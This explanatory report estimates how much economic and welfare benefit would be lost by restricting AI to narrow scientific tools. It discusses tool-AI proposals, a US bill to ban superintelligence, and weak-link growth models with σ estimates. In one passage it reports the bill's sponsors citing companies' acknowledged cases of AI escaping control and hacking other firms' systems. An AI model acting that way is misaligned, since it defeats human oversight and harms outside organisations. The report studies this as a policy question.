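# How much benefit is lost by confining advanced AI to narrow scientific tools

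## What would it mean to confine AI to narrow scientific tools?

Some proposals for regulating artificial intelligence would let developers build very capable systems for particular scientific tasks but forbid systems that can do most human work on their own. Such a rule would allow AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence and leaves biologists to decide what to do with the prediction. It would ban an AI that could do any office job, including reading email, writing code, negotiating with suppliers and deciding for itself what to do next.

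The case for confining AI to narrow scientific tools rests on existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Confinement would give up whatever the forbidden systems would have added to output, health and well-being. People on both sides call this loss small or enormous, mostly without estimating it, and they often have different restrictions in mind.

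Confinement is a policy that permits advanced AI as narrow scientific tools and forbids general agents. A narrow scientific tool is an AI system for one research domain or task, and people direct it and act on its results. A general agent pursues goals on its own over many steps, across most kinds of work.

### The case for tool AI

The phrase "tool AI" is older than today's systems. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Tool AI*, last edited in 2021, describes a type of AI that resembles a tool rather than an agent, which its proponents expect to be less dangerous. This definition classifies systems by whether they act, without limiting how much they know or how many subjects they cover.

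Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he sorts AI by three properties: autonomy (how far a system acts without a person), generality (how many kinds of task it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). He worries little about systems with only one of these. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but can do nothing else. A small language model is general, but it is neither autonomous nor especially able. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beats the best human players but only plays Go. Systems that combine two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and Aguirre would allow them under close management. He would not allow systems with all three (he calls this keeping the Gate shut), because they could replace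 people and whole organisations, and he does not think anyone could control them.

Aguirre would still allow narrow systems of superhuman skill, general "oracles" that answer questions but take no action, and general systems with human-level but not superhuman ability. He would also allow larger systems that combine several limited components, provided people can follow how they work. All of these would have to stay under human control, with people making the key decisions. Where a system does act alone, its makers would have to state a probability of failure and justify it, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. He hopes that mathematical proof will one day supply such guarantees for AI, but at present it can do so only for short programs and simple properties.

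Aguirre would therefore permit much more than narrow scientific tools, but the limit he sets may be hard to maintain. He concedes in a footnote that greatly increasing one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. A regulator who wanted a margin of safety might forbid the oracles too, and more of AI's benefit would then be lost.

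He thinks "we may lose surprisingly little" by confining AI to narrow tools. He points out that society has barely begun to use the systems it has, and he quotes the economist Michael Webb's guess that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of strong growth without larger successors. Many of the most capable systems are narrow and take little computation to train. By his figure, AlphaFold took about one hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. The world also already has millions of scientists who want better instruments. He grants that cures would arrive later without general agents and calls this "a real cost". He does not say how much later, though the size of the loss depends almost entirely on that delay.

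Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who is president of the same institute, puts the position more bluntly. At a conference in Lisbon in November 2024, as reported in Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he promised "an amazingly inspiring future with tool AI" as long as nobody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means smarter-than-human AI that can do virtually every task. He called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". The last two words concern danger and politics; in his essay *The Hopium Wars*, for instance, he argues that if the United States and China race each other to AGI, the machines will be the only winners. "Unnecessary" is an economic claim that holds only if tools can deliver most of what general agents would, which a conference talk is too short to show.

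### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before the US Congress, would turn some of this into law. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it on September 23, 2026. One reason they gave in a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, was that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases of their AI escaping control and hacking into other companies' systems. Those are failures of agents, the kind of system that confinement would remove. The sponsors also cited the use of AI to create new viruses, a danger that does not require an autonomous system.

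The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause work on "advanced" AI systems. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The pause would apply to systems whose training took 10^25 or more arithmetical operations, and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules in place. After that, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the company would have to submit its plans before development and win final approval before public release. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill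 is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke of AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs". The bill's computing threshold would indeed leave tools of AlphaFold's size legal. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, so on Aguirre's ratio AlphaFold falls tens of thousands of times below the threshold. But the threshold applies regardless of subject matter, so a biology model large enough to cross it would have to wait for the new department, just as a chatbot would.

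The bill also forbids any system that shows even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", and this could ban some narrow tools. One of the six, according to Roll Call, is the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A model that predicts which molecules are toxic is useful to a drug company, but the same predictions could help a poisoner. Whether the model gives "uplift" would depend on how regulators and courts read the word, and a strict reading would ban some of the tools that supporters of confinement want to keep.

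Some general agents might survive the ban. An early summary from the sponsors, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies it to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, but reports of the bill as introduced mention only systems that exceed it. An AI that did every office job about as well as a competent clerk would fall under the early wording but could escape the later one if it had none of the six listed traits. That condition is hard to meet. The first trait, which Del Schlangen quotes in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Schlangen, a critic of the bill, notes that the sponsors describe current models as able to automate such research and to hack into computers, another listed trait, so by their own account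 the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies have already built. If Schlangen is right, people would lose tools they use now as well as future gains.

So the Act bans certain capabilities, and this ban only partly overlaps with a rule that permits narrow tools and forbids general agents.

### Four degrees of restriction

"Tool AI" can mean anything from a protein model to a chatbot that will discuss any subject. This section distinguishes four cases, the last of which is no restriction.

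| What the law permits | Example | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Single-domain models | AlphaFold | Choose the problem, run the experiments, interpret the results, and do all work outside the domain |
| General models that only answer questions | A chatbot with no power to run programs or send messages | Carry out every step that the model advises |
| Autonomous agents, for research only | A system that plans chemistry experiments and runs them in a robotic laboratory | Set the aims, check the findings, and do all work outside research |
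| General agents in all work | An AI that can hold any office job | Physical work that machines cannot yet do, and whatever customers or the law reserve for people |

Strict confinement would allow only single-domain models. A looser form would also allow general models that answer questions. These include much of the tool AI that Aguirre defends and the "Scientist AI" that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. The economic difference between the two forms is large, because a question-answering model can help a lawyer, a teacher or a farmer directly, while a protein model does nothing for them until its discoveries reach the market.

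Allowing agents only for research is a difficult case, because research involves reading, programming, writing, planning and ordering supplies, and an agent that can do all of this has most of the abilities of an office worker. It would be confined to research by its licence rather than by its abilities. The economy would lose the agent's labour outside the laboratory, yet the kind of system that Aguirre fears would still exist, and someone could steal it or use it for other work. Research on AI is also research, so a permission without exceptions would cover the activity that Sanders and Casar most want to stop.

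Economic models do not always divide AI along the same line. A 2025 growth model from the think tank RAND compares a Tool World, where AI only assists people, with an Agent World, where AI can replace them. General chatbots belong in the Tool World, so any loss RAND calculates between the two worlds would not include what society gives up by also forbidding chatbots.

### Output, productivity and welfare

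Economists measure a country's output by its gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services it produces in a year. Output grows when people work more hours, when they have more capital (machines, buildings and software), or when they produce more with the same labour and capital. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, measures the last of these.

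Suppose that hours of work rise by 1 percent in a year and capital by 4 percent, and that labour earns two thirds of national income and capital one third. The extra inputs then account for 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 percent of growth. If output rose by 3 percent, the remaining 1 percent is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Scientific discoveries raise output mainly by raising TFP. General agents could also raise TFP by doing research, but unlike narrow tools, they would act as additional workers in every office that employed them.

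The value of the additional workers depends on what else production needs. A complementary input is something else a process requires that more AI cannot replace, such as laboratory time or skilled manual work. For example, a model might propose a thousand candidate drugs a week when the laboratory can test only fifty. A better model may improve the choice of the fifty, but a list of two thousand candidates would be hardly more useful. Laboratory time is then the bottleneck, the scarce input that limits total output.

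The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If ham becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to cheese and a sandwich bar responds by using about 20 percent more ham for each kilo of cheese, σ between ham and cheese is about 2. Between bread and fillings, σ is close to zero, because the bar would still need fillings even if bread were free. When σ is below 1, every input is essential, meaning that there is no output without it, however much of the other input is used. Much of the disagreement about general agents is about whether AI's work can easily replace the work that remains for people, as ham can replace cheese, or still requires it, as bread requires a filling.

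Even a perfect forecast of GDP would not settle how confining AI affects welfare. A cheap pill that replaced years of hospital treatment could lower GDP while giving patients decades of life. GDP also leaves out most of the value of leisure and unpaid care. Distribution matters too, because a thousand dollars does more for a poor household than for a rich one, and general agents might change the distribution a great deal. Aguirre cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators in which automation raises wages up to a point, after which wages collapse because machines replace people wholesale, even as output keeps rising. In such an economy, a ban on general agents would lower GDP but could leave many workers better off, unless the government would otherwise have shared out the gains from automation.

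### Which loss counts

The quantity to estimate is the welfare cost of confinement, the well-being that society forgoes by choosing narrow tools over general agents, before anyone counts the difference in risk:

welfare cost of confinement = welfare with general agents − welfare with narrow tools

The benefit lost through confinement is the total value of advanced AI minus the value that narrow tools would still provide. If general agents would add 100 units of welfare to a world without advanced AI, and narrow tools would add 70, confinement would lose 30 units. If the tools would add only 10, it would lose 90.

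Both camps tend to argue from total benefits. When the bill's sponsors announced their plan, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, objected that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, advance science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. That may be true, but some of those gains would come from systems that confinement allows, and only the rest should count as a loss from the policy. Webb's 20 or 30 years of growth has the opposite problem. It suggests that the 70 in the example is large, but doesn't help establish whether the 100 should be 75 or 1,000. It also concerns general language models, which strict confinement would not permit.

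Delay also adds to the lost benefit, because people who die before general agents are built miss whatever those agents could have done for them. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so a decade's wait would be too long for some 600 million. Aguirre argues that humanity can wait until someone knows how to build AGI safely and that almost everyone will still enjoy the rewards, which is fair if the wait is short.

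Any estimate of the welfare from narrow tools also has to be based on how those tools would develop under the ban. Developers increasingly use general AI to build better AI. According to Reason, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic's models were recently improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that most of the acceleration came from the use of AI in research and development. If general agents speed up work on protein models in a similar way, banning those agents would slow the permitted tools too, and an estimate that ignored this slowdown would understate the loss.

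## How does a bottleneck limit what AI can add to the economy?

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply the logic of the overloaded laboratory to a whole economy. They calculate how much richer a country would be if machines did some of its work infinitely well and the rest of the work stayed as it was. The answer depends only on the share of spending that goes to the automated work and the elasticity of substitution, σ. Comparing the result for research alone with the result for all office work gives a first rough estimate of the benefit lost by confining AI to research.

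### Weak links

The economist Michael Kremer described this kind of bottleneck in his 1993 "O-ring" model. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts that the model is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The flight would have failed however good the shuttle's other parts were. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out a similar limit with computers: the owner of a desktop machine has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s but is not 100 million times more productive. A person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though the computer can invert it instantly.

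To put this into mathematics, divide all the work in an economy into the tasks that AI takes over, with output A, and all other tasks, with output B. Total output Y then follows from a weak-link production function:

Y^(−k) = a·A^(−k) + b·B^(−k), where k = (1 − σ)/σ

The weights a and b measure the importance of each group of tasks. When σ is below 1, k is positive: about 2.33 at σ = 0.3, 1 at σ = 0.5, and one third at σ = 0.75. A negative power turns large numbers into small ones, so as A grows, its term shrinks towards zero. Further growth in A then adds almost nothing, and output depends almost entirely on B.

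In an extreme example from Jones and Tonetti, all the weights equal 1 and every task but one has infinite output. Total output then equals the output of the remaining task. If the other tasks' output is large but finite, total output is even lower. This limit applies only when σ is below 1, because at 1 or above, infinite productivity in a single task would make total output infinite.

### The gain from infinite automation

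The derivation takes three steps. It begins with the cost share s, the fraction of total spending that goes to the tasks AI will take over. In a competitive market, a group of tasks earns what its last unit adds to output. Differentiating the production function on that assumption gives

s = a·A^(−k) / Y^(−k)

A's term makes up a fraction s of the right-hand side of the production function, and B's term makes up the remaining 1 − s.

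Now let AI become infinitely productive at its tasks. A goes to infinity and its term vanishes, leaving only b·B^(−k). Since B has not changed, this term still equals (1 − s)·Y^(−k), where Y is the old level of output. The new level, Y′, therefore satisfies

Y′^(−k) = (1 − s)·Y^(−k)

Finally, divide both sides by Y^(−k) and raise them to the power −1/k. Because 1/k equals σ/(1 − σ), the result is

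Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ = 0.5, k is 1. Suppose output is 1 and AI takes over tasks that make up a third of the economy's costs. The right-hand side of the production function falls from 1/3 + 2/3 to 2/3, so output rises to 1 ÷ 2/3, or 1.5, a gain of 50 percent.

Earlier models of this kind expressed the gain in terms of the fraction of tasks that machines perform, but nobody knows how to count tasks. Jones and Tonetti's formula requires only the share of spending, which national accounts record, and a value for σ. It no longer includes the number of tasks or their weights.

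They also need some strong assumptions, which Jones and Tonetti list in their January 2026 slides. The set of automated tasks is fixed, so free software does not lead to bus drivers being replaced. The other tasks continue exactly as before, and automation has no effect on the production of new ideas. The gain is a one-time rise in the level of output, after which growth returns to its old rate.

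### Software and all cognitive work

Jones and Tonetti first apply the formula to software, which many people expect AI to automate early. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. If every task that software now performs became infinitely productive, output would rise by 0.9 percent at σ = 0.3, 2 percent at σ = 0.5 and 6 percent at σ = 0.75. In a talk to Stanford alumni in May 2026, Jones gave the rule of thumb that an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by that task's share of GDP. The rule is right for small shares when σ is 0.5, and overstates the gain when σ is lower.

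In their other example, which is much closer to a general agent, AI automates all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one third. (The half is a placeholder. In their slides, they suggest measuring it later, for example from the pay of graduates.) At σ = 0.3 they report a gain of 18 percent, though the exact figure is closer to 19. The gain is 50 percent at σ = 0.5 and 238 percent at σ = 0.75.

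Infinite productivity in a third of the economy would make the whole economy only 19 percent larger, because the work in the other two thirds would still happen at its old pace. An unlimited supply of legal advice, for example, does not help much with laying bricks or changing dressings.

The gain depends heavily on σ. In January, Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 as their standard value, and their slides showed a gain of 50 percent. By the end of March they had lowered the value to 0.3, and the gain fell to 18 percent with no change in what the AI could do. Jones's article in the summer issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* has a similar gain of 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist, but for AI that replaces half of all inputs to the economy. The formula gives that figure when σ is 0.2. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* argues that remote work and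 other work probably substitute for each other easily. The economy doubles in its most conservative scenario and grows more than tenfold in its optimistic one.

The gain also grows faster than the share automated. At σ = 0.3, automating two thirds of the economy by cost would raise output by 60 percent, compared with 19 percent for one third. Jones told the alumni that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. If the 20 links had equal cost shares, output would rise to 2.25 times its old level, a modest gain only when compared with the infinite improvement in those links. Automating 95 percent of the economy would raise output to 3.6 times its old level.

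### Research alone, compared with all cognitive work

Jones and Tonetti do not compare narrow tools with general agents, but this report uses their formula to do so. The calculation below assumes that narrow scientific tools make all research infinitely productive and change nothing else, and that general agents do the same for all cognitive work, including research.

The cost share of research is fairly well known. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics estimates in *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* that spending rose to $993 billion in 2024. Conor Gowder, writing for the non-profit SSTI, puts recent spending at 3.3 to 3.4 percent of GDP. Some of that money pays for equipment and manual laboratory work, which better software cannot replace, so 3 percent is a reasonable round figure for s.

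| σ | Gain from automating research (s = 3%) | Gain from automating all cognitive work (s = 1/3) | Difference, in percentage points of output | Research gain as a share of the cognitive gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3% | 19% | 18 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 50% | 47 | 6% |
| 0.75 | 9.6% | 238% | 228 | 4% |

By this estimate, narrow tools would capture only 4 to 7 percent of the static gain from automating all cognitive work, or about 5 to 8 percent if research is 3.4 percent of GDP instead of 3. Both ranges assume that the tools do all research infinitely well, which is generous because no collection of protein and weather models comes close to that.

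Strong bottlenecks reduce what society gives up by forbidding general agents, because they hold back the agents as well as the tools. At σ = 0.3, where bottlenecks are stronger, confining AI to tools causes a one-time loss of 18 percent of output. At σ = 0.75, the loss is more than twice present output. The proportion of the benefit lost seems to count against Aguirre's view that society would lose "surprisingly little" by keeping to tools, but the size of the loss matters too.

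Narrow tools could disappoint while general agents cause an economic explosion only if the bottlenecks in research are much harder to get round than those elsewhere, or if agents can remove bottlenecks that tools can't. People sometimes predict both outcomes, arguing that laboratories and clinical trials will hold narrow tools back. An agent that designed and ran robots might remove such bottlenecks, but the formula excludes this possibility because it assumes AI leaves physical work unchanged.

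When bottlenecks are strong, assuming infinite productivity hardly affects the result, though it may seem the least realistic part of the exercise. If AI only doubled the output of cognitive work, the same production function would give a gain of 14 percent at σ = 0.3, three quarters of the gain from infinite productivity. A tenfold increase would give almost all of it. At σ = 0.75, where bottlenecks are weaker, doubling would give a gain of 24 percent, a tenth of the full gain.

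The looser form of confinement bans agents but allows question-answering models, which might well let a lawyer or an engineer get twice as much done. If that were true of cognitive workers in general, and σ were as low as 0.3, the ban on agents would reduce output by about 5 percent instead of 18. So a large part of the loss in the table could come from forbidding chatbots, which many supporters of tool AI don't want to do.

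### What happens when the freed workers move

The formula holds the other inputs fixed, which has a strange implication. When AI takes over all cognitive work, the accountants and programmers who used to do it stop contributing to production. None of them retrain as nurses or electricians, so the remaining tasks gain no workers.

A baker spends a third of the day on accounts and two thirds baking, and cannot sell a loaf without doing both, so the elasticity of substitution between the two tasks (σ) is zero. Software then takes over the accounts for free. The bakery makes the same number of loaves if the baker goes home early, but 50% more if the baker spends the freed time baking.

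The same reasoning applies to the economy as a whole. Suppose for simplicity that all tasks use the same mix of labour and capital. Then the automated tasks, with cost share s, had been using a fraction s of all inputs, and the remaining tasks had been using 1 − s. When all the inputs move to the remaining tasks, each of these gets 1/(1 − s) times as much as before, and B rises in the same proportion. The total gain is the old formula multiplied by this increase:

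(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)) × 1/(1 − s) = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

The exponents σ/(1 − σ) and 1 add up to 1/(1 − σ). For cognitive work at σ = 0.3, the first factor is 1.19 and the second is 1.5, so output rises by 78 percent instead of the 19 percent from the first factor alone.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show that automation concentrates a given amount of labour on fewer tasks, and that when tasks are complements, this has the same effect as making labour more productive. The exponent 1/(1 − σ) also appears in their model and in Jones and Tonetti's analysis of past automation, although Jones and Tonetti leave the movement of labour between tasks out of their software and cognitive examples. Something similar happens within a single job. In the model summarised in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), when a machine takes over one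 of a worker's tasks, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better, which can raise the worker's income.

The 78 percent is an upper estimate for this case because it assumes that every remaining task gets 50 percent more of everything it uses, including machines and buildings, while automation frees only people. Suppose that a third of income goes to cognitive workers, a third to manual workers and a third to capital. If all the cognitive workers took manual jobs and were worth their old wages there, manual labour would double while capital stayed the same, and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48 percent. Investment could eventually close the gap to 78 percent. But many of the workers would be worth less in their new jobs, because a skilled tax lawyer, for example, may not be a skilled plumber.

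Workers also need time to move to other jobs. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), workers displaced by AI have to search for jobs in other occupations, and some are unemployed in the meantime. The 19 percent figure is therefore a better guide to the first years after automation, while the higher figures are a better guide to what might follow once people and capital have adjusted.

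Confinement loses more output when workers can move to other jobs. If researchers also moved to other work, automating research would raise output by 4.4 percent at σ = 0.3. The difference between agents and tools would then be 74 percentage points, four times as large as before. Tools would still capture nearly the same proportion of the agents' gain, about 6 percent at σ = 0.3 and 3 percent at σ = 0.75.

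### Research is not like other output

All of these figures treat research as something that people produce and use up within the year, like a haircut. This error matters more here than in Jones and Tonetti's own examples. It implies that a country that spends 3 percent of its income on research cannot gain much from doing it better.

But a discovery lasts, and any number of people can use it at once. Thousands of biologists can look up the same AlphaFold prediction, and later researchers can build on it. What firms and governments spend on research measures its cost, which may be far less than the research is worth to everyone who later uses the results.

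Jones and Tonetti know this, and Jones told the alumni that ideas are the source of long-run growth. In their larger simulation of the coming decades, society spends part of its output on research, which produces ideas that make both machines and people more productive at every task. Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that this model is still incomplete, because its single stock of ideas improves all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever is holding them back. If a shortage of nurses limited output, for example, someone would try to invent a machine that lifts patients. Narrow tools could help with such inventions, which would loosen a bottleneck that the static formula treats as permanent.

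Even a small effect on growth would change the comparison. If narrow tools raised TFP growth by half a percentage point a year for 30 years, output would end up 16 percent higher, more than ten times the static gain of 1.3 percent from automating research at σ = 0.3. General agents would also do research, so they would raise growth too. If they raised it by as much as the tools did, and the workers they replaced did not move to other work, the total gain after 30 years would be about 18 percent with tools and 38 percent with agents. The tools would then provide 46 percent of the agents' benefit, compared with 7 percent when growth effects are left out. If agents added one percentage point a year to growth and tools added half a point, the tools' share would be 29 percent.

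## Do the bottlenecks bind, and for how long?

In the static formula, the benefit lost by banning general agents depends heavily on σ. Economists have estimated σ thousands of times, though almost never for AI, and the more careful estimates mostly fall below 1. So there is good evidence that bottlenecks exist, but it is much less clear how tight they are or whether they will last once machines start doing the work that is scarce today.

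### Estimates of σ

Most of the evidence concerns capital and labour. Economists estimate how much firms change their mix of machines and workers when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Havranek, Gechert and colleagues collected 3,186 such estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but they put it at 0.3 after correcting for three problems that had raised it. Researchers and journals publish some results more readily than others, many studies compare whole countries that differ in much besides wages, and many ignore the condition that firms buy machines only until the last one just pays for itself.

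Jones and Tonetti, who also use 0.3, cite higher estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 from Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, and 0.4 to 0.5 from Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*. They think these figures set an upper limit on the σ in their own formula. When wages rise, a firm can put more machinery into tasks that machines already do, or give machines a task that people used to do. Estimates from real firms include both responses. The weak-link formula holds the division of tasks fixed, so its σ excludes the second response and must be smaller.

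Young also found that the productivity of capital tends to fall when the productivity of labour rises, and suggested that the movement of tasks from people to machines might explain this. Automation would have this effect because it concentrates workers on fewer tasks and spreads the existing machines over more. Jones and Tonetti's figures for US private business since 1950 show the productivity of labour growing by 2.3 percent a year and that of capital falling by 1.0 percent a year. This supports their view of the economy as a set of tasks passing from people to machines, but it doesn't favour any particular value of σ.

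Computers provide a rougher test. When an input gets cheaper, its share of total spending rises if σ is above 1 and falls if σ is below 1. Information technology's share of US private-business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late-1990s dot-com boom. It has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. Jones and Tonetti take this as a sign that σ is below 1.

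The direction of the change fits their view, but its size does not fit a σ of 0.3. For an input with a small share, the share moves roughly in line with price^(1 − σ). Suppose that computing has become ten times cheaper since 2000, which is probably an understatement. At σ = 0.3, its share should have fallen from 4.3 percent to about 0.9 percent. It actually fell to 3.0 percent, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.85. Jones and Tonetti's model can explain the gap if computers took over new tasks in those years, which would have pushed their share back up. That is plausible, but it means the share depends on the spread of automation as well as on σ, so the share alone cannot determine σ.

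### AI against people

The σ that matters for confinement is the one between the cognitive work that AI agents would take over and the work that would be left to people. None of these estimates measures it, because the capital in them is mostly buildings, vehicles and machinery.

Epoch AI's analysis of remote work, by Matthew Barnett, comes closer. He had the language model GPT-4o sort the tasks in a US database of occupations and found that people could do about 34 percent of them remotely. During the Covid pandemic, roughly a third of American workers moved their jobs home, yet GDP fell by only 9.2 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. If in-person work were a tight bottleneck, he argues, output should have fallen much further. He fitted a production function to the data and got a σ of 12.9, which he tells readers to take "with a huge grain of salt". For a pessimistic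 case, he borrowed a value of 0.5 from studies of how people substitute between food and other goods.

Eberly, Haskel and Mizen also estimate that σ between work at home and work at the workplace is above 1. They calculate that output in six rich countries, which fell by about 13 percent during the pandemic, would have fallen by about 23 percent if only workplaces had been producing.

But working from home changes where people do tasks, not which tasks the economy needs. Accountants at home still did the accounts, and cleaners still had to go to the hospital. The jobs that moved home were the ones best suited to it, and governments were propping up spending at the time. The pandemic is therefore good evidence that much office work can happen anywhere, but not that more office work could make up for fewer cleaners.

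Barnett's other benchmark is σ between skilled and unskilled workers, which he puts near 4 based on a survey of 72 studies. Havranek, Irsova and colleagues reviewed 76 studies of the same question in *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable Than Commonly Thought* and reached the opposite conclusion. The average reported value was 1.9, and after correcting for publication bias and measurement error, they estimated 0.6 to 0.9 for the United States.

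Even that narrower range leaves most of the question open. Suppose that agents multiplied the output of cognitive work by a thousand, that this work made up a third of the economy's costs, and that the people they displaced did no other work. The weak-link production function would make the economy 1.8 times its original size at σ = 0.6 and nearly 6 times at σ = 0.9. Both values of σ are below 1, so both imply a bottleneck, but most people would notice only the one at 0.6.

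A value of σ estimated from ordinary changes may also not hold for very large ones. A hospital with plenty of cheap clerical help can replace some visits with telephone appointments, so clerical work and nursing look like fairly good substitutes at first. After the easy replacements are made, more clerical help can't do the work that remains, such as setting broken bones.

### Freezing automation in 1950

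Jones and Tonetti's history of US productivity comes closest to a past trial of confinement. They ask what would have happened if, after 1950, machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did but had taken over no new ones. Combine harvesters would have become faster and cheaper every year, while people would have kept welding car bodies and typing letters by hand.

Their starting point is an equation that splits TFP growth in two:

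TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus all other sources of productivity. Jones and Tonetti calculate it from the automation rate, which is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. They use 1.7 percent for private business since 1950. Labour's productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year. At σ = 0.3, the concentration of workers on fewer tasks contributed 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.4 points, which is slightly more than all of that growth and leaves a baseline of about −0.1 percent. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, so machines must have supplied the other 1.3 points. Capital earned about 35 percent of income, which implies that machines improved 3.6 points a year faster than people (the rounded figures give slightly more).

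Under the freeze, that rapid improvement continues but adds less and less to growth. Machines do their fixed set of tasks ever more cheaply, and because σ is below 1, the share of income going to those tasks shrinks. By 2023 capital's share would have been close to zero, compared with an actual 42 percent. The economy would have lost 1.0 of its 1.2 points of annual TFP growth, or 87 percent using unrounded figures. Compounded over 73 years, that loss would have left productivity at less than half its actual level.

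The loss would have built up slowly. Jones and Tonetti's formula for single industries, applied to the averages above, implies that the freeze lowers productivity by about 2 percent after ten years, 14 percent after thirty and nearly 30 percent after fifty. A government that reviewed the policy in 1960 might have thought it did almost no harm.

The 87 percent is a minimum, assuming machines tend to take over the tasks with the highest labour costs first. The estimate also varies with σ, from 57 percent at σ = 0.1 to 134 percent at σ = 0.5, where productivity would have declined. With the freeze starting in 1987, the loss in individual industries ranges from 20 percent of TFP growth in computers to 57 percent in motor vehicles. All these figures assume that machines and people would have improved just as fast under the freeze. But inventors with no new tasks to automate might have given up,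 or put more effort into better tools for people.

The automation rate is the least reliable part of the analysis because it comes from ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list a hundred or more tasks that each sector has needed throughout the period, then estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. By averaging the answers, they estimated that about a third of tasks in private business were automated in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In the published instructions for the car industry, they ask ChatGPT to consider the "fraction of farms" that have automated a task, evidently a leftover from agriculture. In the January version of the paper, they called this measure the key "weak link" in their results.

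Halving the automation rate removes most of the finding. The baseline rises from −0.1 to 1.1 percent a year, nearly all of TFP growth, and the gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti leave the freeze result blank for this case, but with a gap that small, the minimum loss would be no more than about 3 percent of TFP growth. The experiment therefore gives a reason to think that stopping automation would greatly reduce growth, but the size of the loss depends on the automation rate, which nobody has properly measured.

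The analogy is also imperfect. Narrow machines, such as combines and welding robots, did practically all the automating between 1950 and 2023. A law that let narrow AI spread through offices, farms and factories would permit the kind of automation that produced the growth. It would give up a lot of growth mainly if the remaining tasks need a general system, which is possible because machines took over the repetitive ones first. Strict confinement to science is closer to the freeze because it would keep advanced AI out of most of the economy. Even then, ordinary software and machinery could keep taking over tasks, as they have for decades.

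### Two simulated futures

In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of the coming decades, new ideas from research let machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. This loop speeds up growth, while weak links slow it.

They run the model with two settings. In the slow run, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. In the fast run, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. The table compares the March results with newer ones from slides Jones presented in May. The trend is the path income per person would follow if growth stayed at its initial rate of about 2 percent a year.

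| Income per person | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow run, 2040 | 3% above trend | 4% above trend |
| Slow run, 2060 | 13% above trend | 15% above trend |
| Fast run, 2040 | 2.4 times trend | 3.2 times trend |
| Fast run, 2050 | 7.4 times trend | 23.5 times trend |

In the March version of the fast run, growth starts at 4.2 percent in 2020, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Actual US income per person has not sustained 4.2 percent growth since 2020. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income in the model becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so that date is best treated as the point where the model stops describing an economy.

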